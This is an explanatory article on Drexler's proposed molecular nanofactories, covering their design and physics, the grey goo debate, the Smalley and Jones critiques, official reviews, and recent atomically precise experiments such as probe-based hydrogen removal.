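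Ordinary chemistry already makes atomically precise products, but its molecules drift through a liquid and react wherever they fit. If a surface has a thousand identical sites, a dissolved reagent will react with all of them. A machine that held the reagent could bring it to just one. But somebody has to build the machines, while drifting molecules assemble by the trillion without any. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives two ways to match that output: huge arrays of manipulators, or manipulators that can replicate.

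### One product's path through the nanofactory

Drexler worked out the design of his factory in *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and then in *Nanosystems*. The factory would mostly make "diamondoid" products, which are stiff and made of strongly bonded atoms, like diamond. A carbon atom would reach the finished product in six steps.

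1. Sorting. The feedstock is a liquid containing small organic molecules. Wheels in the factory wall have pockets that each fit one kind of molecule. A pocket picks up a molecule from the liquid, turns inwards and releases it. Some pockets will carry the wrong molecule, so the factory passes its supplies through several wheels in a row.
2. Loading. There is no liquid or air inside, so molecules go only where the machinery takes them. The machinery binds each one to a tool, a rigid handle that fixes its orientation, and removes some of its atoms to expose a reactive end.
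3. Preparing the site. Hydrogen atoms cover the surface of the unfinished product and keep it from reacting. Another tool pulls one of them off, which leaves a carbon atom ready to form a new bond.
4. Bonding. The machinery presses the loaded tool against that carbon atom until a bond forms. The tool then pulls away. Whichever bond is weaker breaks, so the tool must hold its cargo less tightly than the product does.
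5. Resetting. The empty tool goes back for another load. Drexler compared such tools to staplers that hold a single staple.
6. Joining. Once a small block is complete, larger machines join it to other blocks, and still larger machines join the results.

Most of the chemistry would take place in "mills", where tools on moving belts perform the same operation on each of a stream of identical workpieces. Mills are efficient but inflexible, so the factory would use programmable arms, each about 100 nanometres long and 30 wide, for varied work. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a version in which mills make blocks up to a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) across and arms assemble them. Ten stages of progressively larger and slower machines would make a one-kilogram product, about 20 centimetres across, in about an hour.

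Drexler calls this branching arrangement convergent assembly. If every machine joined a thousand pieces, ten levels would be enough to get from molecules to a car. This would take an enormous number of small machines, but they would weigh little. A kilogram of carbon contains 5 × 10^25 atoms, so placing them all in an hour would take about 1.4 × 10^16 arms, each placing a million atoms a second. With their supports, the arms would weigh two or three grams in total.

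### Why the tools must be stiff

Atoms at room temperature never stop moving, so a tool above one site keeps shifting towards the neighbouring ones. Neighbouring carbon atoms on a diamond surface can be 0.25 nanometres apart, so a tool that shifts by much more than 0.1 nanometres may react with the wrong atom.

An arm resists sideways movement like a spring. Pushing its tip a distance x from its resting place takes an energy of ½k_s x², where k_s is the arm's stiffness in newtons per metre. Heat gives a spring an average energy of ½kT. Setting the two averages equal gives a mean squared displacement of kT/k_s, so the typical displacement is

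σ = √(kT/k_s).

At room temperature kT is 4.1 × 10^−21 joules, so a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre gives a displacement of 0.02 nanometres. Larger displacements quickly become rare. Compared with its chance of being at the target, the tip's chance of being a distance x away is smaller by the factor

e^(−k_s x² / 2kT).

| Stiffness (N/m) | Typical displacement (nm) | Factor for a displacement of 0.1 nm |
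|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.064 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 6 × 10^−6 |
| 20 | 0.014 | 3 × 10^−11 |
| 30 | 0.012 | 2 × 10^−16 |

An arm with a stiffness of 1 newton per metre would be almost useless for this work, because heat would often carry its tip to the wrong place. At 10, misplacements are rare by everyday standards but still too common for a factory. A block of diamond one micrometre across contains about 180 billion atoms, so an error rate of 6 × 10^−6 would put about a million of them in the wrong place. (The true rate would also depend on how readily the wrong site reacts.)

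Drexler calculated that his arm could make some reactions with an error rate of 10^−15, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. If placing each atom took one operation, about one such block in 6,000 would contain a mistake. In a popular account he gave a more cautious rate of one in a trillion, but claimed that large products would have "just a few atoms out of place". That claim is too optimistic, because at this rate a kilogram of carbon would contain 50 trillion misplaced atoms. They would be far apart and might do little harm in a solid beam, but a factory made of parts with these errors would need spares.

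Stiffness depends strongly on shape. For a rod fixed at one end, it is proportional to Ed⁴/L³, where E is the material's elastic modulus, d is the rod's thickness and L is its length. A solid diamond rod with the dimensions of Drexler's arm would have a stiffness of about 120 newtons per metre. A rod of the same length but a tenth as thick would be 10,000 times less stiff, and thermal motion would move its tip by more than half a nanometre. Drexler's arm is hollow and full of gears, so it would be less stiff than a solid rod, which is why he made it short and thick. Protein is hundreds of times softer than diamond, so the tip of even a solid protein rod the size of Drexler's arm would move by about 0.1 nanometres.

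Everything between the tool and the workpiece also has to be stiff, including the arm's base, the casing and the clamp that holds the workpiece. These parts act like springs joined end to end, so three parts with a stiffness of 30 newtons per metre each have a combined stiffness of only 10 newtons per metre. The need for stiffness also limits how small the arm can be, because an arm scaled down tenfold in every dimension is a tenth as stiff. Cooling the arm from room temperature to 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, reduces the tip's thermal motion as much as making the arm almost four times stiffer would.

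### Why small machines can work quickly

A small arm moving at the same speed as a large one finishes each stroke sooner because it has a shorter distance to travel. An arm a million times shorter can complete a million times as many strokes per second.

The smaller arm can move as fast as the large one without breaking. Suppose a part of size L and density ρ swings at speed v. Its mass is about ρL³ and its acceleration about v²/L, so the force on it is about ρL²v². Dividing by its cross-section, L², gives a stress of about ρv². The size cancels out, so a given material can withstand the same speed at any scale.

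Drexler's arm wouldn't need to move fast, because each stroke would be only about 10 nanometres long. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, puts the speed of its tip at one centimetre a second, which is slower than most industrial robots but enough to complete a stroke in about a millionth of a second.

Output per kilogram also rises as machines shrink. If a machine needs a fixed number of strokes to process its own mass of material, making it a million times smaller lets it do this a million times faster. In a 2003 debate quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Drexler gave this as the main reason to expect high productivity from molecular manufacturing.

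Small machines have to move slowly, though, because friction would otherwise overheat them. If drag increases in proportion to speed and to the area of the sliding surfaces, the heat released per cubic metre increases as v²/L, where v is the speed and L is the size of the machine. Freitas considers arms that move 100 times faster, but expects the extra heat to cause damage and errors.

### The performance that *Nanosystems* claims

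The first page of *Nanosystems* lists capabilities that Drexler considered physically possible and practical. All of them come from calculations, and nobody has measured any of them in a working nanofactory. The table below compares some of them with present technology or living cells.

| Quantity | Drexler's calculation | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per device | Over 10^6 a second | A bacterial ribosome joins about 20 amino acids a second |
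| Time for a production system to double | Under 10^4 seconds (2.8 hours) | *E. coli* takes 20 minutes in rich food |
| Volume of a logic gate | About 10 cubic nanometres | About 14,000 on a 2024 chip, by Rintamaki's rough estimate |
| Time for a gate to switch | About 10^−10 seconds | About 10^−12 seconds today |
| Energy lost per switch | Under 10^−21 joules | About 10^−18 joules today |
| Computing per watt | 10^16 instructions a second | About 3 × 10^12 simple 8-bit operations a second for an Nvidia H100 |
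| Strength of large parts | Over 5 × 10^10 pascals | About 2 × 10^9 for strong steel |

The computer in these calculations is mechanical, with gates made of tiny rods that slide to block or release one another. Drexler chose them partly because they were easier to analyse than electronics at that scale, where quantum effects matter. They would switch more slowly than today's transistors but lose much less energy. The figure of 10^−21 joules is below the Landauer limit at room temperature, 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, so it can apply only to steps that don't erase information.

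Drexler also lists a compact computer that carries out 10^21 instructions a second. At the efficiency he gives, it would use 100 kilowatts, the rate at which he thought a coolant could remove heat from one cubic centimetre. The coolant would carry small packages of ice, which would absorb heat as they melted.

Rintamaki, who does nanotechnology experiments, checked the list against the later chapters. He concludes that the mathematics works well enough to be interesting, even if real machines turn out slower or weaker than the book suggests. He found the basis for making a kilogram in an hour with 1.1 kilowatts of waste heat, but no explicit calculation for 10^16 instructions per watt. He doubts that the electric motors could convert over 10^15 watts per cubic metre, because the estimate neglects friction and electrical resistance. He also says later work found more sources of friction in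 mechanical computers than Drexler had counted.

The factory's estimated waste heat of 1.1 kilowatts for an hour is about 4 megajoules per kilogram of product, less than a tenth of the electricity needed to smelt a kilogram of aluminium. But Freitas reports that Drexler expected about 100 megajoules per kilogram from the chemical methods that were easiest to envisage. With those methods, making a kilogram in an hour would release about 28 kilowatts of heat. A desktop factory might still work, but it would need powerful cooling or have to run more slowly.

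A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences examined Drexler's work at the request of Congress. According to GiveWell, the committee's report named no specific technical flaw in his calculations. It still concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency that such systems would eventually reach. The scaling arguments behind the table are sound physics, but its final figures also depend on thousands of parts and reactions that nobody has tested together. *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories*, written by proponents, opens by saying that a great many problems stand in the way of demonstrating feasibility.

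### From free assemblers to fixed factories

Many popular descriptions of molecular nanotechnology still follow Drexler's earlier picture. According to the Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*, in 1986 he described assemblers as devices that could bond atoms in virtually any stable pattern. Each assembler would be a microscopic robot with its own arm and computer. It could copy itself, and many assemblers could build a product together. Drexler's early work emphasized self-replication because he had started with living cells as his model.

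The nanofactory's arms and mills are fixed in place, and each has a narrow job. None could copy itself. They depend on the factory for sorted molecules, power, cooling and instructions. Drexler has also dropped the idea of a universal assembler, a machine that can make any possible object, and told GiveWell that atomically precise manufacturing does not include one.

A factory that can make all its own parts can multiply. If each one-kilogram factory made another every hour and used 1.1 kilowatts, the factories would need as much power as all of humanity uses now after about 34 doublings, or a day and a half. They would run short of electricity and feedstock long before then. Somebody would have to supply both and install each new factory.

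*Nanosystems* also describes a small self-contained assembler as a possible early step. It would carry out only about 200 operations a second and take about a day to build something as complex as itself, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. It would be simpler than a factory but much less productive, because it would have to do every job with one arm.

### "Grey goo"

Drexler also raised the best-known fear about molecular nanotechnology, now called "grey goo". He warned in *Engines of Creation* that tough, omnivorous replicators could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". The scenario attracted wide attention in 2000, when the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in Wired magazine about technologies that could copy themselves.

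In his paper, published the same year, Freitas estimates how fast such replicators could destroy the biosphere. He calls the process "ecophagy", the eating of an ecosystem. He argues that the danger is mainly to living things, because they contain both carbon and energy. The Earth's crust has little of either that a nanomachine could use. Living things have a total mass of about 5 × 10^15 kilograms, just under a quarter of it carbon.

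He assumes that the simplest free-living replicator would have about 70 million atoms and could copy itself in 100 seconds. If nothing slowed it down, its descendants would use up all the carbon in living things in about two hours. But replicators drifting on the wind from a single place would need about a month to cover the Earth, or 40 minutes if they were released at a million places. A shortage of sulphur could also make copying up to 41 times slower, because existing designs for nanomachines contain much more of it than living things do.

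Heat is a tighter limit. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, converting the biosphere would release about 5 × 10^23 joules, as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in a month. The Earth would have to radiate this heat as well as the heat from sunlight. Freitas uses the same radiation law that sets the temperature of a Dyson sphere, and finds that the replicators would need about 20 months to convert the biosphere without warming the Earth by more than 4 degrees. If the last doubling took only 12 days, the average surface temperature would reach the boiling point of water. Much faster conversion would begin to cook or burn the material before the replicators could use it.

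Freitas calculates that once replicators had converted about 0.001 percent of the biosphere, they would have to slow down to keep their heat from warming the Earth's surface above 27 °C. The remaining 17 doublings would then take about seven months instead of half an hour. He concludes that people could detect an outbreak early enough to stop it.

This conclusion depends on the energy figure and on how fast the replicators work. If copying took only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, the last doubling could take less than 20 minutes without boiling the Earth's water, though no known design is that efficient. Slow replicators would be harder to detect. By Freitas's formula, a population that consumed a tenth of the biosphere each year would warm the Earth by well under 1 degree, so people would have to notice the dying vegetation or find the machines by sampling. They would then have to stop the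 replicators, and for that Freitas relies partly on defensive nanomachines, which nobody has built either.

Freitas thinks that such replicators are very unlikely to arise by accident. A machine that could digest every kind of living thing, survive outdoors and copy itself would be much harder to design than a factory that runs on purified feedstock. Chris Phoenix and Drexler developed this point in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (*Nanotechnology*, 2004), arguing that a manufacturing system doesn't need to move around, feed on natural materials or evolve. Factories can make more factories, so capacity can grow exponentially without any machine that could live on its own. Drexler summarised the message in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004): systems that don't self-replicate are a simpler and more efficient way to manufacture.

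The argument is convincing about accidents, because a nanofactory would stop without its feedstock, as a car does without petrol. But it doesn't rule out someone making grey goo deliberately, and GiveWell reports that Phoenix thinks somebody will probably try eventually. He and Drexler consider other dangers more likely and more urgent, above all the rapid and cheap production of weapons. Drexler has suggested nanofactories that can make only a limited range of products, excluding weapons. This would protect people only if owners couldn't remove the restriction and nobody built a factory without it.

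## Physical and chemical objections to molecular nanotechnology

Chemists objected to Drexler's proposals before he published *Nanosystems*. Garfinkel's *Critique of Nanotechnology* (1990) collected the views of several at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One complained that Drexler treated molecules as rigid, though they bend and vibrate. Another thought some parts of his mechanical computer could not exist. Garfinkel added that a single atom would stick to a robot arm, which might not have enough energy to shake it off. Drexler replied that his language had sometimes suggested building atom by atom, but that his machines would guide small reactive groups of atoms. Later critics developed all these complaints.

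### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. He set out two objections in *Scientific American* in 2001. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces the exchange of letters that followed.

Smalley called one objection "fat fingers". When an atom forms a bond, the ten or so atoms around it shift too, and he argued that a robot would need a separate finger to control each of them. The fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so they could not all fit into a space about a nanometre across.

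Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold a reactive molecule by one end and press the other end against the product. The other atoms would need no fingers because bonds to their neighbours already hold them in place. Smalley answered that a larger building block would need even more fingers because it contains more atoms. But ribosomes join amino acids of 10 to 27 atoms each without gripping every atom, so the objection rules out only machines designed to control each atom separately.

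"Sticky fingers" is the problem that Garfinkel had raised: an atom that bonds to the tool may stay there. It will move to the product if the product binds it more strongly, and the difference doesn't have to be enormous. Suppose that the cargo's energy is lower by ΔE on the product than on the tool. If heat has time to shuffle the cargo between the two, the chance that it stays on the tool is roughly

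e^(−ΔE/kT).

To match Drexler's error rate of 10^−15 at room temperature, ΔE must be about 35 kT, or 1.4 × 10^−19 joules, which is about a quarter of the energy of a carbon–carbon bond. If all of that energy became heat, placing a kilogram of carbon one atom at a time would release about 7 megajoules, nearly twice Drexler's estimate for the whole process. The machinery might recover some of the energy, however. Stickiness therefore limits the choice of tools and may add to the heat, but it doesn't prevent the transfer.

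### Whether precise chemistry needs enzymes and water

Smalley raised a more serious objection later in the exchange. Drexler had compared his machines to enzymes and ribosomes, so Smalley asked where the enzymes would come from and how they could work without water, which helps proteins fold and surrounds charged molecules as they react. He argued that machines that depend on water could make little beyond the materials of living things, and could not make steel, copper or silicon crystals.

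Drexler answered that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes. Rigid tools would bring the molecules together, and chemical groups fixed beside the reaction site would perform some of the functions that water and enzymes perform in cells. He also pointed out that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without living cells.

Smalley's claim about water is too strong. Industrial catalysts for polypropylene arrange its units in a highly regular pattern, and water ruins these catalysts. They show that precise reactions can happen in dry conditions. But they act on whichever molecule drifts into them, so they don't show that a mechanical arm could make such reactions happen at a chosen place.

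In his last letter, Smalley explained why he thought a robot arm would fail. Three numbers give a molecule's position and three more give its orientation, so an arm can control six. A reaction involving 20 atoms has 60 coordinates, and its energy depends on all of them. Chemists picture this energy as a landscape in which stable arrangements are valleys and reactions cross the passes between them. Smalley said that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but usually not the desired one.

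However, the arm does not need to control all 60 coordinates. Atoms vibrate about 10^13 times a second, so they can settle into a low-energy arrangement millions of times faster than an arm can complete a stroke. The designer has to make sure that the lowest energy barrier out of that arrangement leads to the right product, and that the barriers to wrong products are much higher. Such a path may not exist for a given reaction. In that case, Drexler advised trying other reactants or positions, or making something different. Smalley replied that he had seen no convincing evidence that the list of reliable reactions would be anything but "a very, very short list".

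The faster a tool works, the fewer reactions it can use reliably. If it holds two molecules together for a tenth of a microsecond, they get about a million chances to react. For fewer than one operation in 10^15 to fail, the energy barrier can then be at most about 10 kT. Holding them together for a full second raises the limit to about 26 kT, so more reactions qualify, but it makes the arm millions of times slower and gives unwanted reactions more chances to occur. Some reactions might therefore suit a laboratory instrument but not a factory.

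By the end, Drexler and Smalley agreed that fingers that grip individual atoms would not work. They still disagreed about how many reactions a nanoscale arm could perform reliably, and neither had an experiment that could settle it. Rintamaki thinks Drexler won the argument. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, reports that none of the specialists it interviewed described the exchange as conclusive.

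### Cells as a precedent

Proponents and critics of molecular nanotechnology both cite cells as evidence. Thermal motion does not by itself prevent molecular machines from working, since ribosomes work at ordinary temperatures with all their parts in constant thermal motion. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* adds that cells contain recognisable girders, motors, bearings and ratchets.

Cells are a weaker precedent for the accuracy Drexler expects. A ribosome typically inserts one wrong amino acid in several thousand. Cells copy their DNA with about one mistake in a billion letters, but only because enzymes check and repair the copy. Drexler's error rate of 10^−15 is a million times lower. Rintamaki, who takes molecular nanotechnology seriously, does not accept biology as proof that it would work, because the materials and surroundings are so different.

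The physicist Richard Jones, author of the book *Soft Machines*, thinks that the precedent points towards a different technology. In Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004), he argues that cells are highly adapted to the physics of very small things in water. A tiny object in water stops almost as soon as nothing pushes it, because viscosity overwhelms its momentum. Water molecules knock it about at random, which is called Brownian motion, and strong surface forces make it stick to whatever it touches. At a public debate in Nottingham in 2005, transcribed in *NanoDebate*, one speaker expressed the first two effects in an equation:

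force = friction coefficient × velocity + random force.

The equation omits the term for mass times acceleration because it is negligible. Cells take advantage of these conditions, using Brownian motion to deliver molecules and surface forces to help proteins fold. Jones expects engineers to succeed sooner by copying these methods than by shrinking gears and pistons, an approach he describes as working "against the grain".

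Jones's argument is convincing for a machine that has to swim through blood, but less so for a nanofactory. A nanofactory would have no liquid inside, so its parts would face no viscosity or bombardment by water molecules, though they would still vibrate with heat. Drexler also objected that evolution has never explored machines that work without water, so the success of cells in water is little evidence about the alternatives. In his reply, Jones agreed that a design can be best only for a particular environment. He would not rule out Drexler's machines at 3 kelvin in an extremely good vacuum, but considered machines that work in ordinary conditions more interesting, particularly for medicine. Drexler's calculations are mostly for room temperature, so Jones was conceding much less than Drexler claims.

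### Problems inside a sealed factory

After the Nottingham debate, Jones turned his doubts into research questions in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*. Most of these questions apply even to machines in a vacuum.

One objection is that the parts may not hold their designed shape. Atoms at a bare surface lack some of their usual neighbours, so they often shift and bond to one another in a new pattern. Jones mentions evidence that some small diamond clusters are most stable with a graphite-like coating. Gears a few nanometres across have a lot of surface for their size, and many designs also contain bent bonds. Designers have often drawn them with software that represents bonds as springs. As Rintamaki notes, such software cannot show bonds breaking or forming, so it can display an intact gear whose atoms would rearrange in reality.

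Covering a surface with hydrogen gives the outer atoms the bonds they lack. In a comment on Jones's *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, the Nottingham physicist Philip Moriarty names hydrogen-covered diamond as one of the few surfaces that keep their regular pattern and have no loose bonds. A part also doesn't need the most stable arrangement of atoms. Diamond is less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure, but it lasts because its atoms would have to cross a high energy barrier to rearrange.

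As a rough estimate, suppose that any of the 4 million atoms in Drexler's arm could ruin it by crossing an energy barrier E, and that each has 10^13 chances a second. For the arm to last a year on average at 300 kelvin, E must be about 62 kT, less than half the energy of a carbon–carbon bond. Many solid structures could meet that standard. But if friction warmed the same arm to 400 kelvin, it would last about five seconds. Parts with bent bonds would need a generous safety margin and good cooling.

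Friction would make nanomachines less efficient and could overheat them. Jones reports that *Nanosystems* greatly underestimates friction where simulations of sliding diamond surfaces allow a direct comparison. Proponents reply that atomically smooth surfaces can slide very easily if their atoms don't line up, because the forces on different atoms mostly cancel. The Foresight Institute quotes *Nanosystems* on this point in response to worries about wear. Rintamaki says that experiments first demonstrated such low friction in 2004. Jones accepts that clean diamond has low friction by everyday standards, but nanomachines would have so much sliding surface that even a little friction could overheat them. Energy also leaks from the intended motion into random vibration whenever bonds stretch too far to behave like ideal springs.

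Calculating how much energy a particular bearing would lose is difficult. Hogg, Moses and Allis (2017) devised a way to estimate drag in molecular bearings from random fluctuations in fairly short simulations, so comparing designs takes less computation. If drag increases with speed, a factory can compensate by slowing down. With 100 times more drag than Drexler assumed, a factory running ten times slower would produce heat at the same rate. Making a kilogram of product would then take ten hours instead of one and use ten times as much energy. Slowing down would not help if the surfaces bonded to each other and seized up.

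Thermal motion affects more than the tip of the arm. Jones accepts the method in *Nanosystems* for calculating how far the tip moves, and agrees that the movement can be smaller than an atom. But he points out that the arm is the only engineering design to which the book applies the calculation. In a real machine the mountings would shake too, and many parts would have to mesh while all of them moved. He wants simulations of complete mechanisms in which nothing is artificially fixed in place. Stiffer, bulkier parts or lower temperatures might solve the problem, but would make the machine slower and less convenient.

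Drexler's design for a motor is less complete than his design for an arm, because *Nanosystems* only outlines the motor and doesn't specify its materials. The motor would use static electricity, with charge crossing small gaps by quantum tunnelling so that the metal surfaces never touch. The current falls about tenfold for each extra 0.1 nanometres of gap, so small vibrations would change it a great deal. The atoms on the metal surfaces might also rearrange. If this design failed, another might work, since cells have rotary motors, but a factory needs one that works in a vacuum.

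Raw materials have to enter the sealed interior without letting in water or oxygen. Drexler's design does this with sorting wheels, which resemble the pumps in cell membranes. Jones objects that those pumps are flexible and make mistakes, and that stray molecules in a nanofactory could react with exposed tools and ruin them. Drexler uses several wheels in a row, which would greatly reduce the problem. If each wheel let through one wrong molecule in a thousand, and their errors were independent, five would reduce the rate to one in 10^15. At two carbon atoms per molecule, about 25 billion contaminants would get in during the production of a kilogram of product. The factory has about 1.4 × 10^16 arms, so fewer than one arm in 500,000 would meet a contaminant.

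This estimate assumes that nothing leaks around the wheels, and adding more wheels would not prevent leaks. A factory could make the job easier by starting with purified chemicals, but a medical robot could not, and Jones warns that proteins in the blood would clog its valves. Freitas has suggested protective coatings and mechanical scrapers for such devices.

### Each reaction needs its own demonstration

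In *Nanotechnology*, his introduction to the Nottingham debate, Moriarty (2005) accepts the central idea that a computer can control chemistry one atom or molecule at a time. He objects that *Nanosystems* lacks the "machine language", meaning detailed reactions for particular materials. He wrote that nobody had yet carried out even the simplest step in the book, mechanically pulling a single hydrogen atom off a surface.

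A small change in a reaction's surroundings can change the result. The atom or molecule being placed may bond to an atom next to its target or attach at the wrong angle. The tool may also lose an atom to the surface or pick one up, which alters it for the next operation. In a laboratory, researchers can stop, inspect the tip and reshape it. A factory arm working a million times a second would have to detect the change automatically and replace the tool before it spoiled more of the product.

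Small error rates add up over a long sequence of steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, a part that needs n steps comes out perfect with probability pⁿ. At 99 percent reliability, only about one part in 23,000 would come out perfect after 1,000 steps. An arm of 4 million atoms, built with one step per atom, would have an even chance of being perfect only if the error rate per step were below about 2 in 10 million. Checking and repair could relax this requirement, but every repair would also need a reliable reaction.

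In the comments on Jones's post, a defender of molecular manufacturing argued that for many uses the choice of chemistry matters less than the engineering. Diamond is only one possible material, and others might be easier to start with. Moriarty replied that every material would have similar problems at its surface. Both points seem right. A factory could use whichever material worked best, so a failure with diamond would not rule out molecular manufacturing. But someone would still have to find and test the reactions for that material, and the factory could make only what those reactions allowed.

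Moriarty expects the technique to work only for a narrow range of materials, and calls the claim that it could make virtually anything "fundamentally flawed". Drexler no longer makes that claim. A narrow range might be enough for strong beams or mechanical computers. But a factory that copies itself needs reactions that can make all of its parts, including the motors, seals and tools.

### Which objections could be fatal

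Most of these problems would have very different consequences if they affected every possible design than if they affected only some.

| Problem | If no design avoids it | If some designs avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Few reliable reactions | A factory cannot make its own parts | Few materials and products |
| Surfaces that rearrange | Parts lose their shape | Simple, compact shapes only |
| Friction and sticking | Parts overheat or seize up | Slower work and more cooling |
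| Thermal motion | Parts fail to mesh | Bulkier parts or a refrigerated factory |
| Contamination | Tools fail faster than the factory can replace them | Purified feedstock, spares and repairs |

Nobody has shown that any of the problems is unavoidable. Jones read *Nanosystems* closely and found no obvious error that invalidates it and no physical law that it clearly breaks. He still expected the technology to be much harder to build than its supporters thought, and doubted that the benefits would justify the effort. These are engineering judgements that cheaper tools or a better design could change.

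The shortage of reliable reactions seems the most serious threat to the full proposal. A factory can run more slowly if friction is too high and use spare arms if some fail. But if no workable sequence of reactions can make an essential part, people would have to supply it from outside or redesign the machine without it. Losing self-copying, and with it exponential growth, would matter more than a tenfold loss of speed.

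### Official assessments

Two official reviews came to different conclusions. Britain's Royal Society said it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. According to Open Philanthropy, the Society's review gave the subject only two pages, which cited the Drexler–Smalley letters, one paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and the opinion of a Harvard chemist. Those pages also seemed to address Drexler's early assemblers rather than his later factories, so they are weak evidence against the factories.

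*A Matter of Size* (2006), a report by the US National Academies' National Research Council, assessed Drexler's work and found no specific flaw in his calculations. The committee began with a narrower question about self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to place them, but chose to consider larger manufacturing systems as well. According to the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, the committee found that self-assembly can make simple materials and devices, but that errors become more likely as the product becomes more complex.

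The committee neither confirmed nor refuted that Drexler's proposal would work. It found his work hard to judge because the work fitted neither ordinary science, which looks for new knowledge, nor ordinary engineering, which designs things that people can build fairly soon. It also said that nobody could reliably identify the best route to advanced systems, and it recommended funding experiments that could be linked to the theoretical models. RAND's *The Potential of Nanotechnology for Molecular Manufacturing* likewise concluded that much basic research was necessary before anyone could realistically assess the technology's long-term prospects.

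In his 2024 review of *Nanosystems*, Rintamaki also calls for experiments. He argues that simulations can rule out a design but can't show that it will work, because exact quantum calculations for large structures are far beyond any computer and the usual approximations may fail. He also criticises Drexler's assumption that damage to a machine will quickly make it stop. A slowly deteriorating part might keep producing faulty work for a long time, so the factory would need sensors as well as spares.

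Jones once said he would reject a $50 million proposal to develop molecular nanotechnology if asked to judge one. He would instead offer the applicants $2 million to study his six challenges and invite them to come back in two years.

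## What has been built with atomic precision so far

Researchers have now done some of the experiments that the critics asked for. These experiments follow two routes, which Open Philanthropy calls "hard" and "soft". On the hard route, researchers use the probes of very sensitive microscopes to move atoms on a solid surface, usually in a vacuum and far below freezing. On the soft route, chemists and biologists design molecules, such as DNA and proteins, that assemble themselves in liquid. Drexler and Jones, who disagree about much else, both told Open Philanthropy that the soft route was more likely to yield progress. Moriarty was more enthusiastic about the hard route.

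### Moving atoms with a probe

A scanning tunnelling microscope holds a sharp needle about a nanometre above a surface and measures the electric current that crosses the gap. The current changes steeply with distance, so the microscope can map single atoms. The needle can also drag atoms across the surface. In 1990 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM reported pulling 35 xenon atoms across a nickel surface to spell the company's name. They worked at about 4 kelvin, and Europhysics News reports that it took them 22 continuous hours, or about 38 minutes per atom. Xenon hardly reacts with anything, so the atoms only rested on the nickel, and the cold kept them from drifting. The experiment positioned single atoms but made no strong bonds.

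*Mechanical Vertical Manipulation of Selected Single Atoms by Soft Nanoindentation* (Oyabu, Custance and colleagues, 2003) describes breaking strong bonds with an atomic force microscope, which measures the force on its tip instead of a current. When the group pressed the tip gently against a chosen atom in a silicon surface, the atom came out. Rintamaki considers this one of the most important papers in the field because the group could both pick up silicon atoms and put them down, at 78 kelvin, by purely mechanical means.

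In 2008 Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues manipulated atoms in this way at room temperature. They pressed a tip against a surface of mixed tin and silicon until the atom at the end of the tip changed places with the one beneath it. By repeating the exchange, they wrote the letters "Si" in silicon atoms. According to NIMS (2008), Japan's institute for materials science, the method also worked on other semiconductors. But an exchange leaves the number of atoms in the surface unchanged, so the method can write patterns but can't build upwards.

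Hydrogen lithography has come closest to practical use. Researchers cover silicon with a layer of hydrogen, then use electrons from the microscope's needle to knock off chosen hydrogen atoms. When they let in a gas, its molecules stick only to the bare spots. Laboratories have used the method to place single phosphorus atoms in silicon and to make transistors and experimental parts for quantum computers. Researchers are still refining it. *Constant di/dz Scanning Tunneling Microscopy* (Mishra and Moheimani, 2024) introduced a new way to control the needle during both imaging and hydrogen removal. The remaining weakness is that the gas molecules land in random orientations. So far the method has placed only a few elements with atomic precision.

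### Carbon chemistry at a chosen site

The best evidence for mechanosynthesis comes from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company funded by the Canadian Bank Note Company and the Canadian government. Freitas and Merkle have co-authored its research. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's method, which addresses an old problem with probes. A metal needle ends in an unknown arrangement of atoms that changes whenever the needle touches something, but producing the same reaction each time requires a tool with a consistent structure.

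The company responded by swapping the roles of the probe and the surface. Its probe ends in a flat silicon terrace, tens of nanometres across, which serves as the building site. Molecules about a nanometre tall are scattered on a second piece of silicon facing the terrace. Each has three legs, a rigid cage and a head of two carbon atoms capped with iodine. When the probe passes over a molecule, the molecule acts as the needle that images the terrace, and it can then serve as a building tool.

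To remove a hydrogen atom from the terrace, the operators raise the voltage until the iodine cap comes off, which leaves a highly reactive carbon end. They line this end up with the chosen atom, set the voltage to zero and bring the two sides 0.2 nanometres closer together. They then back off and take a new image. If nothing has changed, they try again, going 0.05 nanometres deeper each time. In a typical run, the hydrogen moved to the molecule when the two sides had been brought 0.35 nanometres closer. Barrera and colleagues removed the chosen atom in 27 of 28 trials at 4.4 kelvin. Moriarty had called this kind of step the most basic in *Nanosystems* and still undone in 2005, though the book concentrates on diamond rather than silicon.

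According to the company's calculations, the reaction works at 4.4 kelvin because the probe's motion removes an energy barrier that heat would have to overcome in ordinary chemistry. The barrier is at first about 2 × 10^−19 joules, some 3,000 times kT at that temperature, so heat would never carry the hydrogen atom across. As the probe brings the two sides together, the barrier shrinks and then disappears. Moving the hydrogen releases about 3 × 10^−19 joules, more than twice the 35 kT that Drexler's error rate would require at room temperature.

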